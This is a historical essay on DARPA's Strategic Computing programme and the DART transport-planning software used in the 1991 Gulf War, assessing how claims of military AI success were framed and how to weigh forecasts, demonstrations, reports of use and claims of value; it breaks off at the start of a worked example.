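# Claims of military AI success in the late 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War: how they were made, what they left out, and how to judge such claims today

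## Military AI and its funding before the Gulf War

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does wartime work normally requiring human judgement, such as drawing up a plan, recognising a target or understanding a spoken order. In the United States, most of the early money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a small office in the Department of Defense that pays for research. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines and demonstrate them in military applications. In the winter of 1990-91, as US forces gathered for the Gulf War, military planners began to use DART, transport-planning software that DARPA had helped fund. Officials later said that DART had repaid thirty years of government spending on AI. To judge that claim, or similar claims about military AI today, readers need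 to know who paid for the research in the 1980s and what was promised to get the money.

### DARPA and the people it has to persuade

President Eisenhower created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. The agency has no laboratories. Its programme managers, many of whom come from universities, companies or the armed services for a few years, pick a problem and pay outside researchers to work on it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a detailed history of the programme of the same name, reports that in 1981 a staff of 147 handled $576 million, or $7.68 million for each programme manager. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. The two historians never got full access to the agency's files, and found better papers in the garages and attics of former employees.

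DARPA normally develops an idea until it has shown that the idea can work. The Army, Navy or Air Force then has to adopt it and pay for it, and Congress has to approve the money every year. So DARPA answers to the military services and Congress, which mostly cannot judge the research itself and want to know what it will be good for.

In the 1960s AI researchers hardly noticed this. DARPA had become their main source of money after 1962, and it gave most of it to a few universities with very few conditions. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 then limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts. Congress soon repealed the amendment, but the department continued to work much as it had under it. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office at the time, later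 recalled that in submissions to Congress about AI "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations".

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wanted every proposal to state what would count as success and how he would know it was making progress. He complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Before his tenure, about 60 percent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied work. Those proportions roughly reversed while he was director.

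As a result, Congress heard about AI mainly through its expected uses, even if no one lied. Researchers had to describe those uses before they knew whether the work would succeed.

### What "AI" meant in the 1980s

The excitement was mostly about expert systems: programs that apply if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. An invented rule for a program that assigns warships might read:

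*IF the mission is hunting submarines AND the ship's sonar is out of order, THEN the ship is unfit for the mission.*

Another rule might have the program propose a swap if a ship is unfit and a similar one is within two days' sailing. The rules and the facts about the ships are stored in a "knowledge base". A separate piece of software, the "inference engine", finds rules whose IF part matches the facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats the search. For example, a broken sonar leads to the finding "unfit", which starts the search for a replacement. The engine can also work backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts needed to establish it.

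Someone has to extract all the expertise in such a program from specialists and write it down, which is slow work. MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that these programs were also brittle, since a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Companies still bought them. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and by the mid-1980s it estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year.

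Three other kinds of work called AI are relevant here. Machine vision tries to turn a camera image into a description, identifying a road or a rock, for example. Speech recognition turns sound into words. Automated planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It chooses from a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had used an early planner of this kind with a robot called Shakey. Military staffs plan on a much larger scale, and DART later came out of planning research.

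### Selling Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, had helped design the internet's protocols. He believed that microchips, parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) and AI were all ready for large advances, and that university research had been short of money for a decade. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years to develop all three. He would not say exactly which products would result, or when. He liked to compare the research to Lewis and Clark's exploration of the American West, which would have been unnecessary if they could have described beforehand what they would find.

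Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, liked Kahn's proposal but knew he could not get it funded in that form. He had consulted members of Congress and their aides, who told him that this much new money needed a clear purpose. Cooper, who had run a NASA space centre, wanted military applications with target dates. Kahn's next draft partly met this demand. When Kahn went into hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the whole document around applications.

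The outcome was DARPA's plan *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983. It opens with military needs. One story is about a radar that was supposed to track attacking aircraft. The enemy had the same radar and sent in planes in groups of four that fanned out as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Correcting the software took several days, even with a crash effort. DARPA argued that intelligent machines would adapt to surprises like this. It chose three projects to demonstrate this, one for each main service: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier group.

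The budget in the same plan looks different from the pitch. For the first three years DARPA asked for $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. Military applications were to get $48 million of that $295 million, about a sixth. More than half was for the "technology base", which was what Kahn had wanted all along. The timing was also a problem, because the application projects were to start at once but depended on technology that the rest of the programme had yet to invent.

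Funding became urgent after Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project in October 1981 to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the field of expert systems and had long received DARPA money, warned in a book and before a House committee that the United States was about to lose AI as it was losing other industries. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that $50 million was too little for the first year.

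Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and came home thinking that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong track, but Cooper still used the Japanese threat as an argument. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. This is strong evidence because the person who made the case admitted it. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

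The armed services needed persuading as well. Cooper's budget paid for a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and a DARPA programme manager served as the study's executive secretary. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) appeared when the programme had been running for a year. It called the choice of the three projects "absolutely right" and listed four further uses, including logistics management, the field in which DART would later become known. But the members could not agree on how soon any of this would work, and their chairman said so in his covering letter. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, objected that the DARPA plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable".

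People could therefore support Strategic Computing for different reasons and would later judge it against different promises. One participant at a 1985 conference already counted its funding as success: "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money."

### The money runs short

In 1985 the programme spent $68 million instead of the planned $95 million, largely because some of its work moved to Reagan's missile-defence programme. Then Congress cut military research, and in December 1985 it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced automatic cuts across the federal budget. Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Pentagon took larger cuts. DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million in 1986, and 62 percent of that came from the two offices that handled most of the computing work.

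The administration requested $142 million for Strategic Computing for 1986. The programme got $116 million, of which Congress reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University. Funding fell to $102 million in 1987. DARPA's leaders had also become interested in other projects, including anti-tank weapons and an aircraft meant to fly to the edge of space. In 1988 the programme's funding rose to $132 million, its highest ever. From 1985 to 1988 it received about three-quarters of what its founders had planned.

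The cuts of 1986-87 reduced funding for AI research less than funding for computer hardware. The programme's budget for new computer designs fell by almost half, from nearly $40 million to under $21 million, while its budget for AI research fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and then rose to $22.9 million.

These sums are small compared with the usual totals for federal spending on AI. Figures reprinted by the National Research Council show that spending rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988 with Strategic Computing included, and from $57 million to $159 million without it. The two series differ by $116 million for 1986, which was Strategic Computing's whole allocation that year, so the larger series appears to count the programme's chips and parallel computers as AI. Anyone who says that a piece of software repaid the government's investment in AI has to specify which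 total they mean, because the choice can change the amount by more than half.

The worse blow to AI came from inside DARPA. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the agency's computing office. He doubted that the AI of the day, including expert systems, deserved large sums, and he cut its funding heavily before leaving in September 1989. Two months later the Berlin Wall came down. DARPA had justified intelligent machines in 1983 partly as a defence against "massed forces", and the Soviet Union, the most obvious owner of such forces, was now in retreat. Some in Washington wanted a civilian version of DARPA to help American industry compete. Government computing research shifted towards "high performance computing" and scientific problems such as weather modelling.

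By the summer of 1990, then, the people who ran and received AI funding had good reason to look hard for an example of AI that had mattered in a war. We can't judge from that motive whether the example they found was sound.

### Four kinds of claim

Statements about the success of military AI come in four kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 of them a second. The plan for Strategic Computing promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. A reader can ask for the reasons behind such a forecast but can't check it until its target date.

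A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, usually under conditions that its builders helped to choose. DARPA had learned how much the value of a demonstration depends on the test from a five-year speech project that began in 1971 with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Nobody settled the details of the test at the start, and some DARPA managers judged the project a failure even though HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came close to the goals and may have exceeded them. Even a fair test can differ greatly from conditions in the field. The Defense Science Board contrasted a laboratory demonstration, with 100 rules and a day to answer, with a life-or-death application that would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second.

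A report of use is a claim that people relied on the system for real work. It should name the users, give the dates, and describe what they did with the output. It doesn't show whether the system helped, since a staff may run new software because a commander wants it, or run it alongside the old method and trust the old method.

A claim of value is a claim that using a system made things better, faster or cheaper, often by a stated amount. Assessing it requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system, and the system's cost. Digital Equipment's figure of $40 million a year is such a claim, and it is the company's own estimate. To check it, an outsider would need to know how many orders would have gone wrong without XCON, what each mistake cost to fix, and how much the company spent updating the rules.

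## What the demonstration projects of the 1980s promised and delivered

Of DARPA's three application projects, only the Navy's produced software that staff used at work, though less of it than DARPA had planned. The Army's self-driving vehicle drove along a test road in Colorado and across some open country before DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The Air Force's electronic assistant for pilots worked in a simulator but had not reached operational use by the end of the 1990s.

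### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA wanted a robot scout that could plan a route to an objective, drive there while avoiding obstacles, and report what it found. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, the goal was for it to travel more than thirty miles in one trip at almost forty miles an hour (about 50 kilometres at 60 km/h). DARPA expected machine vision to be good enough for "reconnaissance in a dynamically changing environment" by 1993.

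DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, while the machines of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The new computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt. Other researchers in Strategic Computing had to develop such a computer while the vehicle was already driving.

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the vehicle, asked vision researchers what timetable would be reasonable. He thought their answers far too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers protested, and Kelly settled for an easier schedule that they still considered too hard. He wanted ambitious deadlines because he expected them to speed up the research.

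In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site outside Denver. The first demonstration was originally due in November 1985, but late in 1984 DARPA added an earlier one for May. Roland and Shiman suggest DARPA may have done this to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a video camera at the front. Three pieces of software kept it on the road. The vision software found the edges of the road in each image and calculated a row of points along the middle. The reasoning software compared these points with those from earlier images. If they were consistent, it turned them into a path. Otherwise, it constructed a stretch of road from stored data. The control software then compared the path with the vehicle's actual course, as measured by a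 gyroscopic compass and odometers, and corrected the steering.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of fairly straight paved road in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h, which is slower than most people walk. DARPA claimed this was a hundred times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The rules allowed the vehicle to drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the time, and it used the camera for 870 metres.

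The November 1985 course was harder. The vehicle had to drive at 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and come back, this time with no blind driving. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects ahead. The vehicle passed, although it often behaved erratically. The next demonstration, in June 1986, went so well that Kelly held another for the press a few weeks later.

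In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, sent the vehicle across open country. Its software chose the route from a digital map and steered around gullies, bushes and rocks. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in the *AI Magazine* collection *DARPA's Impact on AI*, report that over about a year the vehicle reached 5 km/h and completed about 75 percent of its trials. That completion rate is more informative than any of the public demonstrations because it includes the failures.

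The last formal demonstration took place in November 1987. The vehicle reached the required 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, and drove around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. Its top speed was a third of the original goal, and its engineers had been testing it on the same road for more than two years.

### How the deadlines shaped the vehicle

Martin Marietta spent six months preparing for the June 1986 demonstration. In the last two months its engineers ran over 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. A visitor who watched one good run couldn't tell how the vehicle would do on an unfamiliar road, or even on the same road in different light.

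The engineers knew that light mattered. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac, and the software lost the road. Shadows, repair patches and tracked-in dirt also caused trouble. The University of Maryland, which supplied the road-following software, wrote one program after another. The first had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat, so it ran quickly but failed on hills. A third could handle hills but not curves. A fourth could handle curves too, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

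Even small improvements went wrong. When the engineers installed a device to turn the camera as the vehicle rounded bends, the vehicle veered from side to side until it ran off the road. They corrected the software, but then the 40-pound camera stripped the device's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

Martin Marietta always had another demonstration a few months away, so it concentrated on passing it. The company bought most of its components off the shelf. It chose its image processor because it was available immediately and one of the Maryland researchers knew it well, though it wasn't especially good. After the first demonstration the engineers concluded that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept". One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised that it worked only on roads and couldn't be tested in a car park.

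In July 1985 the company offered to run two vehicles, one for experiments and one for demonstrations. It said the demonstration vehicle "would sacrifice generality in algorithms as necessary to meet demonstration objectives". DARPA therefore had reason to know that a success on the test road might not carry over elsewhere.

University researchers had expected to test their own vision software on the vehicle, but they rarely could. Martin Marietta's staff were busy, Denver was far away, and the company's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used. DARPA had also been slow to sign the research contracts. MIT got its contract in August 1985, three months after the first demonstration, and three other contractors waited until 1986. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

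Carnegie Mellon used DARPA money to turn a Chevrolet van into a test vehicle called Navlab. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. That would not have impressed reporters, but the van let researchers try risky software without an audience.

Relations improved in 1986 and 1987, and some of the research did reach Martin Marietta's vehicle. Carnegie Mellon supplied a path planner, a program for detecting obstacles and a large library of image-processing software. On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful 20 km/h demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project in Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He objected that Martin Marietta spent much of its time looking for existing techniques it could combine for a show.

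DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, which few researchers used. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and had put little into the project. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. The first phase had cost over $13 million.

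Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle held research back because Martin Marietta avoided new ideas for fear of failing in public. That seems right for the first two years, but it is less clear for 1987, when the vehicle used new planning software from Hughes in cross-country trials and did something no autonomous vehicle had done before.

### The Pilot's Associate

In 1983 DARPA described the Pilot's Associate only vaguely, as an electronic crew member that would watch the aircraft's systems, warn of threats, revise the mission plan and take spoken orders. One of the few firm targets was speech recognition in noisy places with a 500-word vocabulary. An Air Force scientist later recalled that the contract's statement of work had become an "almost philosophical document", with no detailed list of functions and performance figures. The engineers therefore had a lot of freedom, but there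 was little anyone could hold them to.

Early studies divided the work among five expert systems. One planned the mission, one checked the aircraft for faults, one assessed the situation outside, one suggested tactics, and one handled communication with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams to build versions for different missions. It awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed, for air-to-air combat, and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft, for attacks on ground targets. Both companies added their own money because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

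When Lockheed first connected its five expert systems, they gave the pilot conflicting advice. Each worked well enough alone and exchanged data correctly with the others, but each followed its own strategy. Brachman and colleagues describe Lockheed's remedy, a "plan and goal graph", as a shared record of what the pilot might be trying to achieve and which plans would serve each aim. The software used it to infer the pilot's intentions from the pilot's actions, so that all five systems could support the same plan.

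The Lockheed team demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. The Good Science Project points out that this did not put the team behind schedule, because the planners expected much faster computers by about 1990. Still, a pilot needs advice on evading a missile before it arrives, so the demonstration did not test the main requirement, which was to run in real time. The McDonnell team did poorly.

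Accounts differ on what happened next. The Good Science Project says the Air Force was so pleased that it chose to aim for a system that could fly within three years. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA, under political pressure to turn research into equipment, ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a product for an existing aircraft. Their version is more convincing because they quote Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who helped manage the project and was shocked by the order.

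The engineers now had to make the system run in real time, and they switched to a more conservative design. They also found gaps in the underlying research. For example, they had no general method for recognising an aircraft's manoeuvre and projecting where it would lead, which is basic to giving advice in air combat.

The final demonstration took place in June 1992. People who needed it to go well officially declared it an "unqualified success". Lizza, who knew the system from the inside, considered the programme a failure and said that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

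### The Navy's battle management software

The Navy project had two main parts. On the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, a system called the Combat Action Team monitored threats to the ships and recommended responses. Carnegie Mellon developed it, but its researchers had no security clearances, so they worked with false data and guessed what the real data looked like. The Navy tried the system in fleet exercises in May 1986 and then took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, even though it couldn't yet keep up with events.

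The better-known part was at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where DARPA and the Navy planned five cooperating expert systems. The Force Requirements Expert System, or FRESH, would track the condition of the fleet's ships and help assign them. The Capabilities Assessment Expert System, or CASES, would compare the strength of American and hostile forces. The other three would simulate campaigns, write operational plans and help with strategy for the whole theatre.

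FRESH came first. Its developers installed a prototype in June 1986 and demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy two months later. Officers could question it in ordinary English through a program that recognised about 5,000 words, including the names and terms naval staff used.

In a master's thesis, *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, the Navy supply officer Sherwood (1988) explained how FRESH worked and studied whether the Atlantic Fleet could use it too. When a ship had a problem, it reported numerical ratings for its overall readiness and for areas such as equipment, personnel and training. FRESH compared these ratings with limits the staff had set. If a rating was bad enough, the ship appeared in a daily summary of vessels that were not ready, or only marginally ready, for combat.

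FRESH could also look for a replacement ship. If an anti-aircraft ship dropped out, the staff could set a high requirement for anti-aircraft capability, and FRESH would list the ships that met it. The staff could ask what would happen to a battle group if its most advanced cruiser couldn't sail, or how long a ship would take to travel between two places. None of these experiments changed the real data.

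The most impressive figure comes from Roland and Shiman, who write that by 1987 FRESH could do in ninety minutes what usually took the staff fifteen hours. They do not identify the tasks or explain how anyone timed them. The Good Science Project repeats the figure, but it relies on their book, so it adds no independent support. Sherwood provides some independent support, because he saw the staff use FRESH to update reports of equipment failures and make decisions. He wrote that work which had taken several hours by hand now took minutes, but he had not set out to measure FRESH's effectiveness and did not compare samples of old and new work.

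FRESH gave faster answers, but Sherwood found serious problems with its data. The database contained duplicate entries, wrong entries and empty fields. For each class of ship, FRESH used the equipment list of the first ship built. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships had at most half of their equipment in common with the first. FRESH could therefore recommend a replacement quickly but be wrong about the equipment on board.

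Roland and Shiman say that by 1987 the Navy was "routinely" using FRESH to monitor its ships in the Pacific, and that the headquarters treated the test version as a working system. But in March 1988 Sherwood called its operational uses "very limited". Both descriptions can be true, because FRESH was used regularly, but mainly to produce the daily summary for staff meetings. The summary didn't give the reason a ship was unfit, so officers had to investigate further. FRESH could also produce five-year schedules for ships, but only after people had spent weeks or months preparing quarterly schedules by hand. Sherwood thought it worked best for "what if" questions.

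The evidence supports regular use of FRESH for a few tasks, but not extensive use, at least up to early 1988. The evidence for CASES is weaker. Work on it began only in August 1987, almost a year late, and it has no counterpart to Sherwood's observations or the fifteen-hour figure. Still, Roland and Shiman conclude that the Navy ended up with two expert systems that performed "useful planning and analysis functions". The second is presumably CASES, since work on the other three started even later.

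Even with these limits, the Navy project did much better than the other two, for fairly clear reasons. The developers worked in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters and received the same data as the staff, through a connection that kept their mistakes from affecting real operations. They delivered new software every 45 to 90 days, and experienced officers tried each version and told them what was wrong with it. The Navy also decided what it needed, whereas DARPA had largely invented the land vehicle's mission without the Army.

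FRESH also had an easier task than finding a road in a video image, because ships reported their condition as numbers and text. Roland and Shiman observe that across Strategic Computing, expert systems did well in planning while machine vision lagged far behind.

DARPA soon offered the Army a similar system, AirLand Battle Management, which was a later addition to Strategic Computing. It said the system could cut the time an army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours, or by 97 percent. The figure is similar to the one for FRESH, but it was a forecast about unfinished software.

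### What counted as success

Roland and Shiman conclude that "Battle Management succeeded". Brachman and colleagues, who write from experience of DARPA's computing office, say that the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". These verdicts concern different projects and apply different standards. Brachman and colleagues are interested in machines that combine perception, reasoning and action. Roland and Shiman credit Battle Management, the Navy project, because it produced something useful, although it delivered only two of the five expert systems in the original design.

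Standards also changed in similar ways while the projects were running. By 1987 DARPA had dropped the goal of battlefield reconnaissance by 1993 from its plans for machine vision. Later that year it abandoned the land vehicle's milestones and called the vehicle a test bed. In 1991 the Air Force managers of the Pilot's Associate, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that the programme's goal was "to provide a pull on the technology base". By that standard, it had succeeded by uncovering "many gaps in technology" for researchers to fill. The Good Science Project, which quotes them, agrees that DARPA's director in 1983 would not have considered the programme a failure.

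There is a good case for this. Cooper and Kelly had argued from the start that difficult applications would drive research forward, so Banks and Lizza did not make up the goal afterwards. More than half of the early budget was for general technology. DARPA also takes on projects that will probably fail, and by some estimates about 85 percent of them do, so counting only finished systems misses most of what the agency produces. Lockheed's engineers learned how to make several expert systems work together, which was useful even without an aircraft to put them in. The Navy project showed DARPA a better way to develop software with the people who would use it. Carnegie Mellon kept improving its vehicles after the Army's was gone. Its Navlab-II, built in the 1990s, drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway, faster than DARPA had asked for in 1983, although it was not a battlefield scout.

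But claims about components need as much checking as claims about whole systems. Navlab-II used neural networks (programs that learn from examples), to which Strategic Computing had given little attention. Navlab-II's successor ran on a commercial notebook computer. So DARPA can take credit for keeping the Carnegie Mellon team going, but less for the technology that made the later vehicles work.

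Roland and Shiman count speech recognition among the clear successes. The Good Science Project makes a similar judgement, citing the 5,000-word vocabulary of the program that answered questions at Pearl Harbor. But Roland and Shiman list that program under language understanding, separately from speech, and the best speech system they describe in 1987 recognised 1,000 words. Recognising a word in written text is much easier than picking it out of someone's voice, and confusing the two makes the progress in speech recognition look about five times larger than it was.

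Counting newly discovered gaps as a success is also a problem, because almost any failed project uncovers gaps. The claim of success would be more convincing if DARPA had said beforehand which questions the Pilot's Associate should answer, and had then shown that the answers were worth the money and could not have come from a cheaper experiment. Navlab suggests that cheaper experiments were possible. Carnegie Mellon had offered to build its first two vehicles for less than $1.2 million, under a tenth of what DARPA spent on the first phase of the Army's.

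Whether the new standards are fair therefore depends on the question. The components, the trained researchers and the lessons about software are all relevant to whether the research money was well spent. But members of Congress had been shown something more specific in 1983, with target dates, so it also mattered to them that the Army did not get its scout and the pilots did not get their assistant.

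## What the DART software did in the Gulf War, 1990-91

DART helped military staffs check and change plans for moving forces overseas, but it did not write the plans. Planners at two US commands used it in the winter of 1990-91, as American armoured units moved from Germany to Saudi Arabia. They used it to see which units would arrive late and to try alternatives. Its main advantages over older systems came from desktop workstations, a relational database and graphical screens, which businesses already had and the Pentagon had been slow to adopt. Programs that could generate much of a plan appeared in demonstrations after the war.

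### A less ambitious kind of project

Barry Boehm, who had worked on software at the aerospace company TRW, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1989, two months after Jack Schwartz left. Boehm was sceptical of AI too, but leading researchers visited him and convinced him that their field depended on DARPA's money. He restored the funding that Schwartz had cut.

The new applications Boehm funded were much smaller than those of 1983. One would help intelligence agencies analyse written documents. Another would help specialists study images, whereas an earlier DARPA project had tried to replace the specialists. DART was the last of the group. Roland and Shiman suggest, as an inference, that Boehm chose well-defined problems because Strategic Computing was nearing its end and might soon "be called to account" for its spending. This is plausible, but after the land vehicle and the Pilot's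 Associate, DARPA's managers also had good technical reasons to pick narrower problems.

Transport planning was a good choice on either account. A transport program, like FRESH at Pearl Harbor, could use data that a headquarters already held. Existing planning was also very slow. Steve Cross, an Air Force major who had recently joined DARPA as an AI programme manager, compared military planners to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight".

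BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a contractor's final report to the Air Force, traces the project to a workshop on using AI for transport planning, which DARPA sponsored in December 1989. The Planning Initiative, a research programme run by DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, followed in January 1990. On 18 May DARPA published Cross's paper *A Proposed Initiative in Crisis Action Planning*. DART was meant to be a quick first demonstration, showing military planners what the programme's research might do for them.

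### From a demonstration to a war

BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, began work on DART in early 1990 with two companies, ISX and Ascent Technologies. Their customer was US Transportation Command, which plans and directs the movement of American forces by air, sea and land. The companies demonstrated their ideas on 25 July and again on 3 August, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait. They installed a first version at the command between 13 and 17 August, when American troops were already flying to Saudi Arabia.

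Soon afterwards the developers dropped their original schedule and worked on what the command needed for Desert Shield. The most detailed record of the result is *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), which employees of three contractors wrote for DARPA. It describes an "intensive operationally oriented development effort" in the autumn of 1990 to meet several critical needs that the command's planning staff had identified.

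Work on DART moved quickly, as the dates of its documents show. Transportation Command issued a concept of operations, which sets out how a staff will use a system, on 30 October. President Bush announced large reinforcements for the Gulf on 8 November, including VII Corps, an armoured force stationed in Germany. Transportation Command issued a functional specification for DART two days later. SRA, one of the contractors, produced a test plan, a test report and a users' manual, all dated 16 November.

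A test plan is normally written first, so that everyone knows what counts as passing before the test begins. We can't tell from these two documents whether this happened. The developers may have agreed on the tests informally and written them up at the end, which would be understandable with a war approaching. Berliner and colleagues say that the concept of operations also took shape roughly in parallel with the software. They list no studies under the heading for risk analysis.

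Planners then used DART at Transportation Command and at US European Command, which was responsible for American forces in Europe. The developers held progress reviews about every two weeks from 10 January 1991, and a log of problems and requested changes begins in February. The log is decent evidence that people used DART, since software that nobody runs doesn't usually have one, but it covers only the last weeks of the fighting, which ended on 28 February.

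Roland and Shiman write that the military used DART to move VII Corps to the Gulf during Desert Shield. European Command was involved, which fits their account, since the corps was leaving its territory. But BBN, which had good reason to advertise DART, claims only that it helped with transport planning for "portions of this operation". Both contractor accounts place DART's use after that autumn's development work, so it apparently gave little help with the first wave of the build-up, from August to early November.

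These accounts make it fairly clear who used DART and in which season, but much less clear what the staff did with its output. None of them identifies which units the planners rerouted or rescheduled because of that output, or what they would have done without it.

### The planner's task

A plan for moving an army is largely a list, or movement database, which the military calls Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data (TPFDD). Each line covers a unit, a batch of supplies or a group of people travelling separately, and gives the size of the load, the places it will pass through and the dates it has to meet. In an invented example, a tank battalion leaves its German base on day 5, is ready to load at Bremerhaven on day 8, lands at the Saudi port of Dammam between days 25 and 32, and reaches its desert camp by day 36.

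Berliner and colleagues treat a database of about 7,000 lines as medium-sized and one of 40,000 as large. Any single line may look sensible, but all of them draw on the same ships, aircraft and ports. To check whether the whole plan can work, planners run a transport simulation that uses the movement database and the available transport to estimate when each load will arrive.

Before DART, planners kept their databases on a mainframe network and tested them with separate simulation programs. After running a simulation, they often waited days before they could act on its results. Berliner and colleagues complain that creating or changing a database would "often take longer than the crisis" that the plan was for. DART put the database, the editing tools and the simulation on one machine in the planner's office.

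They describe the 1992 version, which probably had more features than the wartime one. A planner starts by loading a movement database from the mainframe, by magnetic tape, floppy disk or direct link. The planner then uses menus to pick out the lines that need work, such as those for every load that goes by sea through Dammam and has to land before day 30. DART turns the menu choices into a database query and displays the results as a chart, with a row for each line of the database and a column for each day.

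Coloured markers on the chart show when each load should be ready, when it should get to its ports and when it must reach its destination. Blue lines between them show air transport and green lines show sea transport. The planner clicks on a marker to change a date or place for one load or for everything on the screen, so moving a whole division's arrival by three days takes a single step. The software can also search for common mistakes, such as dates in the wrong order, a unit with more passengers than its authorised strength, or air transport for cargo that won't fit in an aircraft.

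Then the planner has to describe the transport, including how many ships and aircraft of each type will be available on each day, how fast they travel, how much they carry and how long they take to load. The planner also enters details of the ports and whether the Suez and Panama canals are open.

The planner then runs the simulation. During the war, DART used RAPIDSIM, which other developers had built earlier, mainly for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. RAPIDSIM goes through the loads roughly in order of their latest acceptable arrival dates. For a load going by sea, it compares the fastest free ship with partly loaded ships heading for the right port. It puts as much of the load as possible on whichever ship will arrive soonest, then looks for space for the rest. It handles aircraft in much the same way.

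This simple method can assign a ship to a load near the top of the list even if a later load needs that ship more. Berliner and colleagues described the result as a "gross estimation" of what is feasible. Almost two years after the war, they also warned that DART's totals for sea transport were "not completely accurate at this time".

The simulation's results appear as graphs. Some compare the total tons or passengers due by each day with the total delivered in the simulation. Another shows each load as a dot, plotting its latest acceptable arrival date against its simulated arrival date, with a diagonal line where the two dates are the same. Dots on one side of the line are late loads, and the planner can click on one to see what it contains.

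The planner can then try to fix the late loads, perhaps by sending one by air instead of by sea, moving another through a different port, or starting a third earlier. The planner changes the database or the list of available ships, reruns the simulation, and compares the two sets of graphs.

The alternative simulation, the Prototype Feasibility Estimator (PFE), came with a timeline that marked late units in red and let planners change priorities on the screen. One of its commands replaced a unit's latest acceptable date with the date the simulation had calculated, so the unit no longer counted as late even though it would arrive no sooner. A commander may have good reason to accept a later date, but removing all the red from the timeline did not necessarily make the plan faster.

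### A worked example

Suppose a staff has to move 60,000 tons of equipment through one Saudi port. Its ships can deliver 2,000 tons a day, but the port can clear only 1,500 tons a day. Days are counted from the arrival of the first ship.

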